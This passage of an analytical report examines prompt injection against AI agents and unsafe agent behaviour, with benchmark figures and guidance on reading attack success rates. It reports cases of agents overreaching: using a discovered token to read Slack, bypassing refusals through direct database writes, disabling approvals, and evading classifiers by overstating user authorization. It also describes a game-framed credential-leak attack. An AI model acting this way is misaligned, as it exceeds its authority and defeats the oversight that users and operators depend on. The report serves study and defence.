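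The evidence is mixed on whether one kind of input is safer. Evtimov and colleagues tested GPT-4o with structured text alone and then with a labeled screenshot added. The model began the attacker's task in 27 of 84 tests with the text alone and in 36 with both. Liao and colleagues also found that agents using the accessibility tree could be harder to attack, though they did their ordinary work somewhat less well. In the pop-up study, an agent that received both the tree and the screenshot clicked the pop-up 91.8% of the time when the hidden description repeated the pop-up's message, and 68.1% of the time when the description was empty.

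### How common hostile instructions are on the web

All of these researchers wrote the attacks themselves. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, looked for instructions that other people had already published. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of a large public crawl from October 2025, for 3,963 telltale phrases. After reviewing the matches to remove tutorials, news articles and other pages that only discussed the subject, they confirmed 15,387 injections.

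The crawl contained 12,075 injections, or about one for every 99,000 addresses. Dividing the total number of injections by the number of addresses overstates the rate, at about one in 78,000, because the total includes more than 3,300 injections from separate searches of Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet. Some pages in the crawl held several injections, so only about one page in 124,000 had any. The injections were also concentrated on 285 of the crawl's 24.8 million hosts.

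Few of the injections were meant to steal a user's data. In the full collection, 8,894 were meant to disrupt automated readers, mostly by making a model produce nonsense. There were 4,093 meant to protect personal information or copyrighted text, 3,096 meant to expose bots, and 1,521 meant to get better treatment for a product, a source or a job candidate. Only 13 were meant to extract confidential information, and nine of those targeted the AI system's own instructions. (Some injections had more than one aim.) In the crawl, site operators had written about 81% of the injections, and visitors had written 1.8%, in comments and other contributions. Much of this looks like website owners resisting AI companies' data collection rather than criminals trying to attack someone's assistant.

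The count is a poor guide to a particular user's risk because it measures pages rather than visits. An agent that spends its time on a few popular sites will have a different exposure from one that visits many sites, and the study found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular domains. More importantly, the crawl could not reach mailboxes, private documents or most social media feeds, where a signed-in agent does much of its work and where an attacker can choose the victim. It would also have missed a site that showed hostile text only to AI agents. The researchers searched for known English phrases and did not search images, so they describe their figure as a lower bound on explicit text injections.

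They also tested whether the instructions worked by asking 13 models to summarize 100 of the affected pages in four formats each, for 5,200 runs. When the page was plain text, models followed the injection 3.9% of the time (8% for small models). When the page included its HTML code, models followed it 1.1% of the time, partly because the code shows that a passage was hidden and partly because long pages made some models fail altogether. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and then obeyed it. The models were only writing summaries, so the result doesn't show what an agent that could use email and control a computer would have done.

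### Why filters miss the persuasive attacks

The injections in the crawl were crude. 54 templates accounted for 95% of them, and 99% told the model to abandon its task. A filter could catch many of these. But the 99% figure is partly a result of how the researchers searched, because they looked mostly for phrases of this kind and would have missed a polite request with a plausible reason.

According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026), the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving up information or access. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that read like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. Among several ordinary errands was a request to send an employee's name and address to what the email called a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked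 half the time when the user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about new employees.

A filter that looks for suspicious text will find little in such a message. OpenAI considers detecting it "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie or misinformation", often without the context needed to judge. The filter can't tell from the email alone whether the compliance system is real, because that depends on facts about the company. Swapped values give it even less to detect, since a false account number looks exactly like a true one.

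OpenAI gives no counts for its claim about the trend, but other researchers have reached similar conclusions. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) also treats attacks on web agents as social engineering. *WAInjectBench*, a comparison of detectors for web agents, found that they did well on explicit attacks but poorly on subtle ones. Liao and colleagues tried two detection systems on their 50 high-risk cases, and the best version caught 30% of the injections. When Nguyen and colleagues screened the agent with classifiers built for chat safety, attacks still succeeded about 44% of the time on a particularly vulnerable set of cases.

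Written warnings to the model work less consistently. Nguyen and colleagues reduced attack success from 58.2% to 14.3% by strengthening the agent's instructions, but some models then did worse at ordinary tasks. Cao and colleagues found that a similar warning helped in some combinations of model and website and made matters worse in others.

OpenAI concludes that a system should limit what a misled agent can do. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps refunds and flags suspicious cases rather than relying on the worker to detect every lie. One such limit in ChatGPT checks whether information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user what it would send and asks for approval, or blocks the transmission. This check suits attacks that steal data. It would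 do less against an attack that redirects a payment the user requested, because the harm there is that the money goes to the wrong recipient.

### Demonstrations and confirmed losses

In June 2026, LayerX, which also reported the ClaudeBleed flaw, disclosed that a web page could get agents to copy a user's credentials by presenting the task as part of a game. It built a page with a puzzle that rewarded wrong answers and asked six products to solve it: ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark, Sigma and Claude's Chrome extension. All six accepted the game's rules and then copied login credentials from the user's work account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. None of them flagged this as a violation. According to *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026), LayerX said that OpenAI had fixed the problem, that Anthropic's attempted fix had failed and that Perplexity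 had closed the report without acting. The other three vendors did not respond.

This requirement was false, and it worked on products that people could install, which makes it stronger evidence than a test on a laboratory copy. But the stolen "credentials" were a harmless text file that LayerX had planted, and the user in the demonstration had asked the agent to play the attacker's game. A real attacker would first have to get someone to make that request, or reach the agent another way.

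People can end up reporting demonstrations like this as incidents. OECD's *BioShocking Exploit Exposes Major Security Flaws in AI Browsers* (2026) is an entry on the LayerX disclosure in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its AI-written summary also credits the University of Washington, apparently because it merges LayerX's work with the separate study of the same-origin policy. Estimating losses by counting the monitor's entries would include this case, in which nobody lost anything.

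None of the studies above documents a user who lost money or data to an injected instruction. The benchmarks used copied websites and invented files. Khodayari and colleagues found real instructions on real pages but did not look for victims. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, but it doesn't say how many succeeded or how many came from criminals rather than researchers.

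The lack of documented victims is weak evidence that there are none, especially when an attack only swaps a value, such as an account number. An employee whose mailbox disappears will ask what happened and may trace it to the agent. But if the agent pays a hotel bill into the wrong account, the employee will see a payment they requested, for the expected amount, recorded as their own. When the hotel complains, they may well conclude that they mistyped the account number.

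## Harm done without an attacker

The employee could lose the mailbox even if no one has hidden an instruction in it. For instance, if they ask the agent to tidy up old receipts, it might interpret "tidy up" as "delete" and remove the whole folder.

This kind of harm has four main causes. An agent may misunderstand the request. "File the claim for my last trip" is ambiguous if the employee has been away twice, and the agent may choose the wrong trip. An agent may also do more than it was asked, for example by filing the claim and "correcting" an older one that nobody mentioned. It may work around a barrier. If the expense system requires a manager's approval above a certain amount, the agent could split the claim in two so that each half stays under the limit. Or it may carry out a request that sounds harmless but is harmful in context, such as forwarding the hotel's paperwork to a client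 at the employee's request when one page shows the company's full credit card number.

### Finishing the task and breaking something else

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tests what happens when an ordinary task puts something else at risk. The researchers made 45 new versions of 40 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could already complete. They kept the user's instruction the same and left a safe way to finish, but added something to the computer that the agent could damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, and the researchers added visits to other sites that the agent should leave alone.

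The agent finished all 45 tasks but broke at least one of the added safety conditions in 17 of them (37.8%). A benchmark that checked only for completion would have scored it 100%. It did worst on tasks where it could overwrite or delete something.

Adding a second model to approve each action barely helped. With Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the reviewer, unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15 and safe ones stayed at 28. The reviewer corrected one unsafe run and stopped another, but it also stopped a run that had previously succeeded. In a separate test of single actions, it judged 79.9% correctly overall but only half of those taken from the altered tasks. The reviewer apparently also had trouble detecting the details that the agent missed. The test set is small and Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a current model, so the 37.8% is mainly useful as a warning that completion scores don't show whether a task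 was completed safely.

### OpenAI's workplace tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for newer models, tested in realistic applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. Each task could be completed safely, but OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke errors, using ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. The error rates therefore overstate how often an agent would go wrong in ordinary use.

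OpenAI tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of written instructions to the model on when it must ask the user before acting. Users get this policy by default.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
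| Data disclosure | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized outside communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Circumvented restrictions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Using the newer model, Astra, made more difference than adding the policy. Astra's overall rate without the policy was less than half of Sol's rate with it. The policy helped Sol a great deal, especially with transactions, but there was much less for it to prevent in Astra.

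Unauthorized transactions fell for both models when OpenAI added the policy, but Astra's data disclosure rate did not. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One possible reason is that a payment usually has an obvious point at which to stop and ask, whereas an agent can disclose data while doing something that looks routine, such as sharing a dashboard with a group that turns out to include outsiders. A rule to ask before disclosing data works only if the model notices that it is about to do so. Sol's disclosure rate did fall, so the policy prevents some disclosures, but Astra may already avoid that kind without the policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of runs behind these rates, so a difference as small as 4.3% versus 4.5% could be chance. In real use, the policy's benefit also depends on users reading the questions, which they may tire of doing.

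On a page for business customers, OpenAI reports that Astra produced unintended outcomes on an internal computer-use safety benchmark 89% less often than Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. By these figures, Fable 5.1's rate was less than half of Sol's. The 89% figure doesn't match the table, where Astra's rate is about 82% below Sol's, so the figures on the page probably come from a separate run. The comparison with Fable 5.1 is weaker evidence than an outside test would be, because OpenAI designed the benchmark and trained Astra to take care with consequential actions.

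### Barriers and overeager actions

Another set of mostly low-stakes tests began just after the agent had met a barrier, such as an access-denied error. OpenAI found that the agent tried to work around the barrier in 64% of runs with Sol, falling to 19% with Astra.

People work around barriers too. An employee who can't open a shared folder may ask a colleague for a copy, and nobody minds. But an error message often doesn't show whether something is broken or someone has deliberately forbidden access. A person who knows the workplace can usually guess which, but an agent may know only that the task is unfinished.

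OpenAI gives examples of more serious overreach from a simulation based on its employees' past use of Codex, its coding agent. The new model, Astra, produced the final turn of each earlier conversation, while another model simulated the tools' responses. When asked to investigate duplicate notifications, Astra found a running service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. When asked to add fake users to a test workspace, it was refused through the normal route and tried to create them directly in the database with administrator access. When asked to set up an hourly helper to fix failing code checks, it switched on every action available through the helper's connections and turned off approval for each one. In the first and third cases, Astra took more access than the task needed even though nothing had blocked it.

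Across 54,218 tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's for behavior that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. Astra's rate was about one task in 1,600. At that rate, someone who gives an agent a few jobs a week would rarely see such a case, but a company running thousands of tasks a day could see several daily if its work resembled OpenAI's. OpenAI attributes this behavior in coding to eagerness to finish the task and an assumption that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

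These results may make Astra look safer than it is if it behaves better when it recognizes a test. Its written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task where either model showed this awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer of the serious flags than Sol. That is somewhat reassuring, but a model could recognize a test without writing that down.

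Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes similar behavior. In rare cases, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. Very rarely, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. Anthropic found these problems in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own.

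The September card also identifies one way a model can learn such habits. Some of the computer-use environments in which Anthropic trained the model unintentionally rewarded it for guessing credentials, and the behavior then spread to other computer-use environments. Anthropic audited the whole set and removed the faulty environments from later training runs.

Other agents have overreached in simpler ways. In *Towards Capable and Secure Autonomous Computer-Use Agents (Student Abstract)*, Mahdy and Rubio-Medrano (2026) tested agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and open-source projects. They found that on certain tasks, agents installed software without authorization every time.

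### Harmless requests in a harmful context

An agent can also cause harm by doing exactly what the user asked. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 handwritten tasks in which the user's instruction is always benign.

The researchers defined an action as harmful if it violated typical acceptable-use policies or compromised the system's security, the user's privacy or the integrity of data. The action also had to have a concrete result, so they considered an agent safe if it opened a phishing site but didn't submit personal information. For most tasks, a language model compared the agent's actions with a written list of what counted as harm, and its verdicts agreed closely with those of human experts. Each agent attempted each task three times, and the researchers counted the task as harmful if any attempt was harmful.

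Most agents produced harmful outcomes on more than 90% of tasks. The rate was 73.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 48.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, the safest model tested. When GPT-5 planned the work and Sonnet 4.5 operated the screen, the rate rose to 92.7%.

These figures cover more than accidental harm. In 159 of the tasks, the threat was already in the environment, such as a phishing page, a scam email or a misleading pop-up. The researchers class the other 141 as harms that the agent initiates, such as forwarding a document containing confidential credentials. The rate on those tasks was 62.4% for Sonnet 4.5 and 40.4% for Opus 4.5. Even this group includes malware, which somebody had to write, and some tasks where the victim is a third party, such as the recipient of an abusive message. Counting the worst of three runs also raises the rates above what a user would see in a single attempt.

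The run records show that the models failed in several ways. In the code injection tasks, both Claude models trusted a project's instructions and ran its setup scripts without reading them. In other cases, the model saw the problem and carried on. For example, Opus 4.5 read abusive messages in full and forwarded them anyway, apparently because it treated passing on such content as different from writing it.

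When the Claude models refused, they nearly always did so at the first step. This works poorly for tasks in which the harm becomes visible only later, when the agent opens the attachment or reaches the payment page.

Multi-agent systems add another problem. A planning model breaks the user's request into small steps, and the model operating the screen may see only those steps. An instruction to "log in to the bank and transfer funds" might lead that model to double-check the site, but "type the username" looks harmless by itself.

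Ding and colleagues tested this explanation on 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had consistently refused when working alone but had never refused as part of the pair. When they gave Sonnet 4.5 the original requests again, 27.9% of the tasks ended in harm. When they gave it the planner's steps joined into one list, 79.1% did. They then asked it to work out the user's request from the steps and used its reconstruction as the instruction, and 86.1% of the tasks ended in harm. Even with all the steps, the model couldn't recover the part of the request that would have made the situation look suspicious.

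The planner still has access to the task's purpose, so it is better placed to refuse. In a separate set of 80 tasks, it refused only five when it had to hand over the work two actions at a time, and only 15 even when it handed over each task whole. Larger steps made it spell out more of the risky plan at once.

Defenses helped unevenly. On 50 tasks that Opus 4.5 had failed in all three runs, an instruction to check for harm cut its rate from 100% to 50%, but Sonnet 4.5's fell only from 98% to 84%. A monitoring system called MirrorGuard reduced the rate on the full benchmark to 16.0% when paired with one open model, but it refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks, which makes it hard to recommend.

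Opus 4.5 was the newest Claude model in the study, and Anthropic has since released several successors. OpenAI's workplace results suggest that newer models handle some of these situations much better, but the two sets of tasks are too different to show how much OS-BLIND's rates would fall with newer models.

### Intending a risky act and completing it

Two earlier benchmarks also combine accidents with other kinds of harm. OS-Harm has 150 tasks in three categories: deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection, and misbehavior by the model. Only the last covers unsafe mistakes during innocent work. When Ding and colleagues ran it, Sonnet 4.5 scored 9.0% and Opus 4.5 scored 9.3%, far below their rates on OS-BLIND. A low score on OS-Harm may largely reflect a model's willingness to refuse openly harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the model will notice harm that arises partway through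 a reasonable task.

In *RiOSWorld*, Yang, Shao and colleagues recorded whether an agent intended a risky act separately from whether it completed one, a distinction that is useful for reading any of these results. They used a language model to judge intention from the agent's reasoning and actions. They judged completion with rules they wrote to check what had happened on the computer, such as whether a file had been downloaded. Across 492 tasks and ten models, the average rate was 84.9% for intention and 59.6% for completion.

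About half of the tasks also involved phishing, pop-ups or other threats in the environment, and many of the others began with a risky or malicious request from the user. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both rates are now out of date, and the gap between them is more informative. On fake login pages, agents showed risky intent in 84.9% of cases but completed the act in only 20.5%. Much of this apparent safety came from the agents' inability to carry out the act, as it did in the prompt injection studies.

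Agents can also complete a risky act they never intended. In Yang and colleagues' tests, agents often tried to close a pop-up by clicking its "X", missed, and clicked the advertisement. More accurate clicking would fix this, but it wouldn't help when a user asks an agent to upload a project and the agent publishes it with private keys still in it. The benchmark classes this as a privacy leak, a category in which agents showed risky intent 97.8% of the time and completed the act 58.8% of the time.

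### Security failure or reliability failure

On a narrow definition, a security failure requires an adversary, so an agent that deletes the wrong folder by itself is unreliable rather than insecure. The distinction is useful because accidents and attacks call for different measurements and defenses. A company can estimate the rate of accidents by testing the agent on typical work. That rate is a poor guide to the risk from attackers, who look for a situation in which the agent fails and then repeat it. A filter that blocks an attacker's hidden instructions can't prevent an accident in which the only instruction came from the user.

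An agent's mistake can do the same damage to the account's owner as an attack. Deleted records are just as hard to recover whatever the cause, and confidential figures sent to the wrong client remain with that client. Failures without an attacker can also be as severe as attacks. Anthropic has described four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The user may not be able to tell a mistake from an attack, since a payment to the wrong account looks the same on a bank statement whether the agent misread a digit or an attacker swapped the account number.

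The narrow definition also makes half of the evidence easy to overlook. OpenAI reports prompt injection under robustness and workplace tests under alignment, in separate chapters of the same system card. A buyer who compares products only by attack success rate would miss that Astra disclosed data in 4.5% of difficult workplace tests with no attacker involved.

Some precautions protect against both attacks and mistakes. If the expense agent has no permission to delete mail, it can't empty the mailbox, whether it is deceived by a forged receipt or misunderstands a request to tidy up.

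## Reading a published attack success rate

Within six weeks in 2026, Anthropic published attack success rates for Claude Opus 5 that ranged from 0% to 90.93%. The rates varied because the tests were different. Someone deciding whether to give an agent access to their mailbox has to find out how the developer measured such a rate before relying on it.

The table shows six of these results. The July results come from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, and the September results come from its card for Claude Fable 5.1, which also covers Opus 5. In all six, the model could reason at length before acting. Probes are classifiers that inspect what a tool returns to the agent, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Auto mode adds a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions.

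| Test of Opus 5 | Attempts per scenario | Protection against injection | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, July | 10 | None | 3.70% | 11 of 129 |
| Browser, July | 10 | Auto mode | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Full computer, July | 200 | None | 0.54% | 1 of 14 |
| Coding, July | 200 | None | 0.56% | 13 of 40 |
| Coding, September, stronger attacker | 200 | None | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
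| Coding, September, stronger attacker | 200 | Probes | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |

### Questions to ask of any figure

An attack success rate can depend heavily on the setting in which the agent worked. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a coding test without safeguards, while on a graphical desktop a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. So a company whose agent files expenses in a browser can learn little from a coding score.

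An attack's success rate depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. In the July browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against the earlier Opus 4.8 without safeguards, but at least one of ten attempts succeeded in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%. Anthropic considers many attempts per scenario generous to the attacker, since a real one doesn't know how the target is set up and risks detection with each try. That is fair for an attack on one chosen person, but Anthropic also notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would compromise one of them on average.

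Many published tests fall between static and adaptive attacks. For coding tests, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker made by the security firm Gray Swan. Gray Swan trains Shade on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it unchanged against the new one, so its attacks are adapted to the scenarios but not to the new model. For the September browser test, professional red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) developed their attacks against Opus 4.7, and Anthropic reused them on later models. An attacker who could practice on the current model might succeed more often.

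An attack success rate should come from a test with the same safeguards the user will have. Anthropic's browser tests compare using auto mode with using no safeguards, but its Claude Cowork always runs the probes, so nobody uses it without safeguards. A user who leaves auto mode off has only the probes, and the browser tests give no rate for that setup.

A success rate measured on few scenarios can change a lot with one result. Each of the 14 computer-use scenarios counts for about seven percentage points, so if a second one had been broken, Opus 5's share of broken scenarios would have doubled.

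### Success within several attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker fails k times in a row with probability (1 − p)^k, so the probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At 1% per attempt, an attacker with 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 14% of the time.

The formula greatly overestimates how often repeated attacks on Opus 4.6 succeed. At a 17.8% success rate per attempt, the model would have about a one in 100 quadrillion chance of withstanding 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports a measured success rate of 78.6% at 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. The formula would put the success rate above 78.6% by the eighth attempt.

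The reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks succeed 36% of the time in one of two scenarios and never in the other, for an average of 18% per attempt. After 200 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the first scenario but not the other, so the success rate is 50%, not 100%. The measured figures for Opus 4.6 fit this explanation. They equal 11/14 and 8/14, and Anthropic's later cards have 14 computer-use scenarios, so all 200 attempts probably failed in three scenarios even without safeguards.

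More generally, if scenario i has its own rate p_i, the expected share of scenarios broken within k attempts is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k. When attempts are independent, putting the mean rate into the formula gives an upper limit on this average, because extra attempts on scenarios that have already broken add nothing. The result can be too low for an attacker who learns from each failure, since p then rises over successive attempts.

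The gap between the formula's prediction and the reported rate grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's attack success rate as 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. The formula predicts 38% for ten attempts, which is fairly close, but 99% for 100.

Opus 5 is an extreme case. Its 0.54% attack success rate on the full computer corresponds to about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts, all of them in one of the 14 scenarios. Attacks succeeded about 7.5% of the time in that scenario and never in the others. Anyone whose task resembles that scenario faces a much higher risk than the average suggests, so the number of scenarios with at least one successful attack is useful alongside the percentage of successful attempts.

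### Two scores for Opus 5 on one benchmark

Much of the comparison between developers uses Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark. Gray Swan built it with several model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions in which participants tried to make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money. Gray Swan removed duplicates and kept attacks that worked across several models. The benchmark covers coding, tool use and operating a graphical interface. Its score is the probability that an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts.

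Opus 5's score within 15 attempts is 2.0% in the July card and 4.8% in the September card. Between the two cards, the test went from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave on the classifiers that block dangerous requests about cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier is triggered, an older model can answer in place of the one being tested. Anthropic calls this a fallback.

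The new attacks are the more likely cause. Anthropic doesn't separate the two effects for Opus 5, but it does for Fable 5.1, where the fallback made almost no difference on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in one of 1,653 runs when the older model answered and in four of 5,471 when Fable 5.1 did. The published rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also rose, from 20.0% to 27.0% within 15 attempts, which is consistent with a harder set of attacks. Opus 5 did not become less secure between July and September, and scores from the two editions aren't comparable.

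Fable 5.1 had an average attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts in the September edition, the lowest in Anthropic's comparison. The rate was 0.0% for tool use and 0.3% for coding, but 4.1% for operating a graphical interface, which is the relevant figure for someone choosing a computer-use agent.

Among other developers' models in that comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant at 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The published figure for OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra is 8.5% within 15 attempts, less than a third of Sol's 27.0%. In the July edition, Sol scored 20.0%, while the less capable GPT-5.6 variants Terra and Luna scored 30.4% and 43.9%. Buyers need to know which variant a product uses, because models with similar names can differ this much.

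These comparisons have two weaknesses. First, a model that the competitors attacked directly tends to look worse than one they never saw, because they tailored their attacks to it. For this reason, Anthropic marked Gemini 3.1 Pro as not directly comparable in July and left such models out in September. Second, the test conditions differed. Gray Swan ran the Claude models without protections specific to prompt injection, but reached other developers' models through their public services, which may include such protections. The benchmark is therefore closer to a comparison of models than of finished products.

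### How the figures changed during 2026

The browser results improved most. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts against Opus 4.8, released in May, and 3.70% against Opus 5. With auto mode on, the rate fell from 0.08% (a single scenario) to zero. In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on 110 scenarios and measured 2.64% without safeguards and zero with auto mode.

The newest or most capable model was not always the most resistant. In the July browser test without safeguards, Sonnet 5, which came out before Opus 5, had a rate of 0.93%, while Mythos 5 had 29.7%. The browser figures also can't be compared with older ones. In late 2025, Anthropic reported browser rates of 8.0% for Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, but these came from a different test, in which an automated attacker made 100 attempts in each environment. The higher figure for Opus 4.8 six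 months later therefore doesn't show that the model had become less resistant.

In coding, a stronger attacker erased most of the apparent progress. Gray Swan trained a new version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Without probes, it succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5 and 56.87% against Fable 5.1. Probes cut these rates to 18.21% and 12.80%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1. Anthropic considers the test highly permissive because Gray Swan trained the attacker on the same scenarios used in the test. The test is a stress test rather than an estimate of everyday risk, but it shows how much a low rate can depend on the attacker.

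The coding results also show that one safeguard can weaken another. In the stronger test, the cybersecurity classifier diverted about 64% of requests from Fable 5.1 to Opus 4.8, which is easier to mislead. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. However, the classifier had probably already diverted many of the most attack-like requests, which weakens the evidence that Fable 5.1 resists attacks.

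The fallback probably also explains why Opus 5's rate against the original Shade attacker rose from 0.56% in July to 2.68% in September. Opus 4.8 served 57% of Opus 5's requests in the later test. Sonnet 5, which had no fallback in that test, stayed at about 0.3%. Buyers should therefore also ask which model answers when a safeguard is triggered.

Published figures can also be wrong. Gray Swan discovered that it had left thinking on in its "without thinking" tests of the Claude 5 models. The July card reported a computer-use attack success rate of 0.39% for Opus 5 without thinking, with one scenario broken. The September card, with the setting corrected, reported 3.57%, with four scenarios broken. The corrected figures suggest that turning thinking off could make the model more vulnerable to attacks, whereas the July figures had made thinking look irrelevant to security.

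Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September. According to its system card, the model performed as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test reported, but was also more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) locates the weakness in text that users paste into the chat. For example, an employee who pastes in a hotel's email presents a stranger's words as part of their own request. The probes inspect what tools return, so they may not catch malicious instructions in that email. A good score on browser tests is little evidence that pasting in such text is safe.

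Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Its system card also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in a review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

### What a result of zero allows

An attack can have a true success rate above zero even if it never succeeds in a test. If the true rate were 2.3%, 129 independent trials would still produce no successes about 5% of the time. The 95% upper confidence limit for zero successes in 129 trials is therefore about 2.3%. For n trials with no successes, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n.

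For Opus 5 with auto mode, the limit applies to the share of similar scenarios that an attacker could break within ten attempts. Ten attempts on the same scenario share a website, a task and a goal for the attacker, so they provide much less information than ten attempts on different scenarios. Counting all 1,290 attempts separately would therefore give a limit that is too low, about 0.23%.

In September, one attack succeeded against the older Fable 5 with auto mode on, in a run where Opus 4.8 had taken over. Chance could easily explain the difference between one broken scenario in 110 for Fable 5 and none in 110 for Fable 5.1, so the result doesn't show that Fable 5.1 is safer when both use auto mode.

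The published test of Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, was much larger, with 100 runs of 500 emails each. Of these 50,000 emails, 16,600 were attacks, an average of 166 per run. The attacker made another 2,638 attempts in 100 chains, refining the attack from one attempt to the next. None of the attacks was scored as a success.

This is encouraging, particularly because strangers can reach a signed-in agent by email and because the chains allowed the attacker to adapt. If all 16,600 emails were independent trials, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.02% per email. But emails in the same run share an agent and a setting, and each attempt in a chain builds on the last. Counting the 2,638 refined attempts separately would give a limit of about 0.1% per attempt. Counting each of the 100 chains as one trial is more cautious, and suggests that a persistent attacker of this kind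 would succeed in fewer than about 3% of chains. Even that assumes the chains were independent of one another.

An attack success rate depends on what the test counted as a success. It might leave out cases where the agent started the attacker's task but stopped halfway, or asked the user a misleading question.

The margin of error on an attack success rate applies only to the kind of attacks tested. Opus 5's July attack success rate in coding, 0.56%, was measured over 8,000 attempts, so chance was a minor concern. The stronger attacker's rate of 90.93% was far outside that margin because the attacks were different.

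### Whether browser injection is nearly solved

The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on the zero attack success rate in 129 scenarios. It also noted that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Good evidence supports the optimistic claim, within limits. Professional red-teamers wrote the attacks, Anthropic kept the environments out of training, and a program checked whether each injection had worked. Anthropic chose environments where the agent always encountered the attack, so it couldn't avoid one by failing to reach it. But the zero success rate was measured on Opus 5 with auto mode in Anthropic's own product. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the same scenarios. A developer who connects the model to a different browser tool can't assume the same protection.

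Anthropic itself has made more cautious claims than the headline. When it launched Opus 4.5, it described prompt injection as far from solved. Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully", in a remark that Willison (2026) quoted the day after the model's release.

OpenAI bases its view on how the attacks work rather than on a test result. It argued in March that a persuasive injection resembles a lie, and that an agent often lacks the facts needed to detect one. No finite set of test scenarios can refute this argument, because an attacker can always write a message that the set doesn't contain. But the argument doesn't show that successful attacks must be common. Email fraud has never been solved either, though filters and bank checks have made it less profitable.

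The two positions are compatible. The browser results show that one well-protected product resisted a demanding collection of attacks, while OpenAI's argument concerns attacks that nobody has written yet. The best evidence that those attacks matter is the stronger coding attacker, which showed that a model can go from resisting nearly every attempt to failing most of them when the attacker improves. That attacker worked in coding rather than in a browser, so it doesn't show that auto mode would fail. Still, "nearly solved" is too strong a description until similarly trained attackers have attacked the browser products with their safeguards on.

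Anthropic retired an earlier Gray Swan benchmark because its models scored at or near the maximum. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had also reached the maximum on commonly used robustness tests, and describes an automated attacker that OpenAI trained through self-play to find new weaknesses. A perfect score on a well-known benchmark is therefore a poor reason to choose one product over another.

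### What developers disclose
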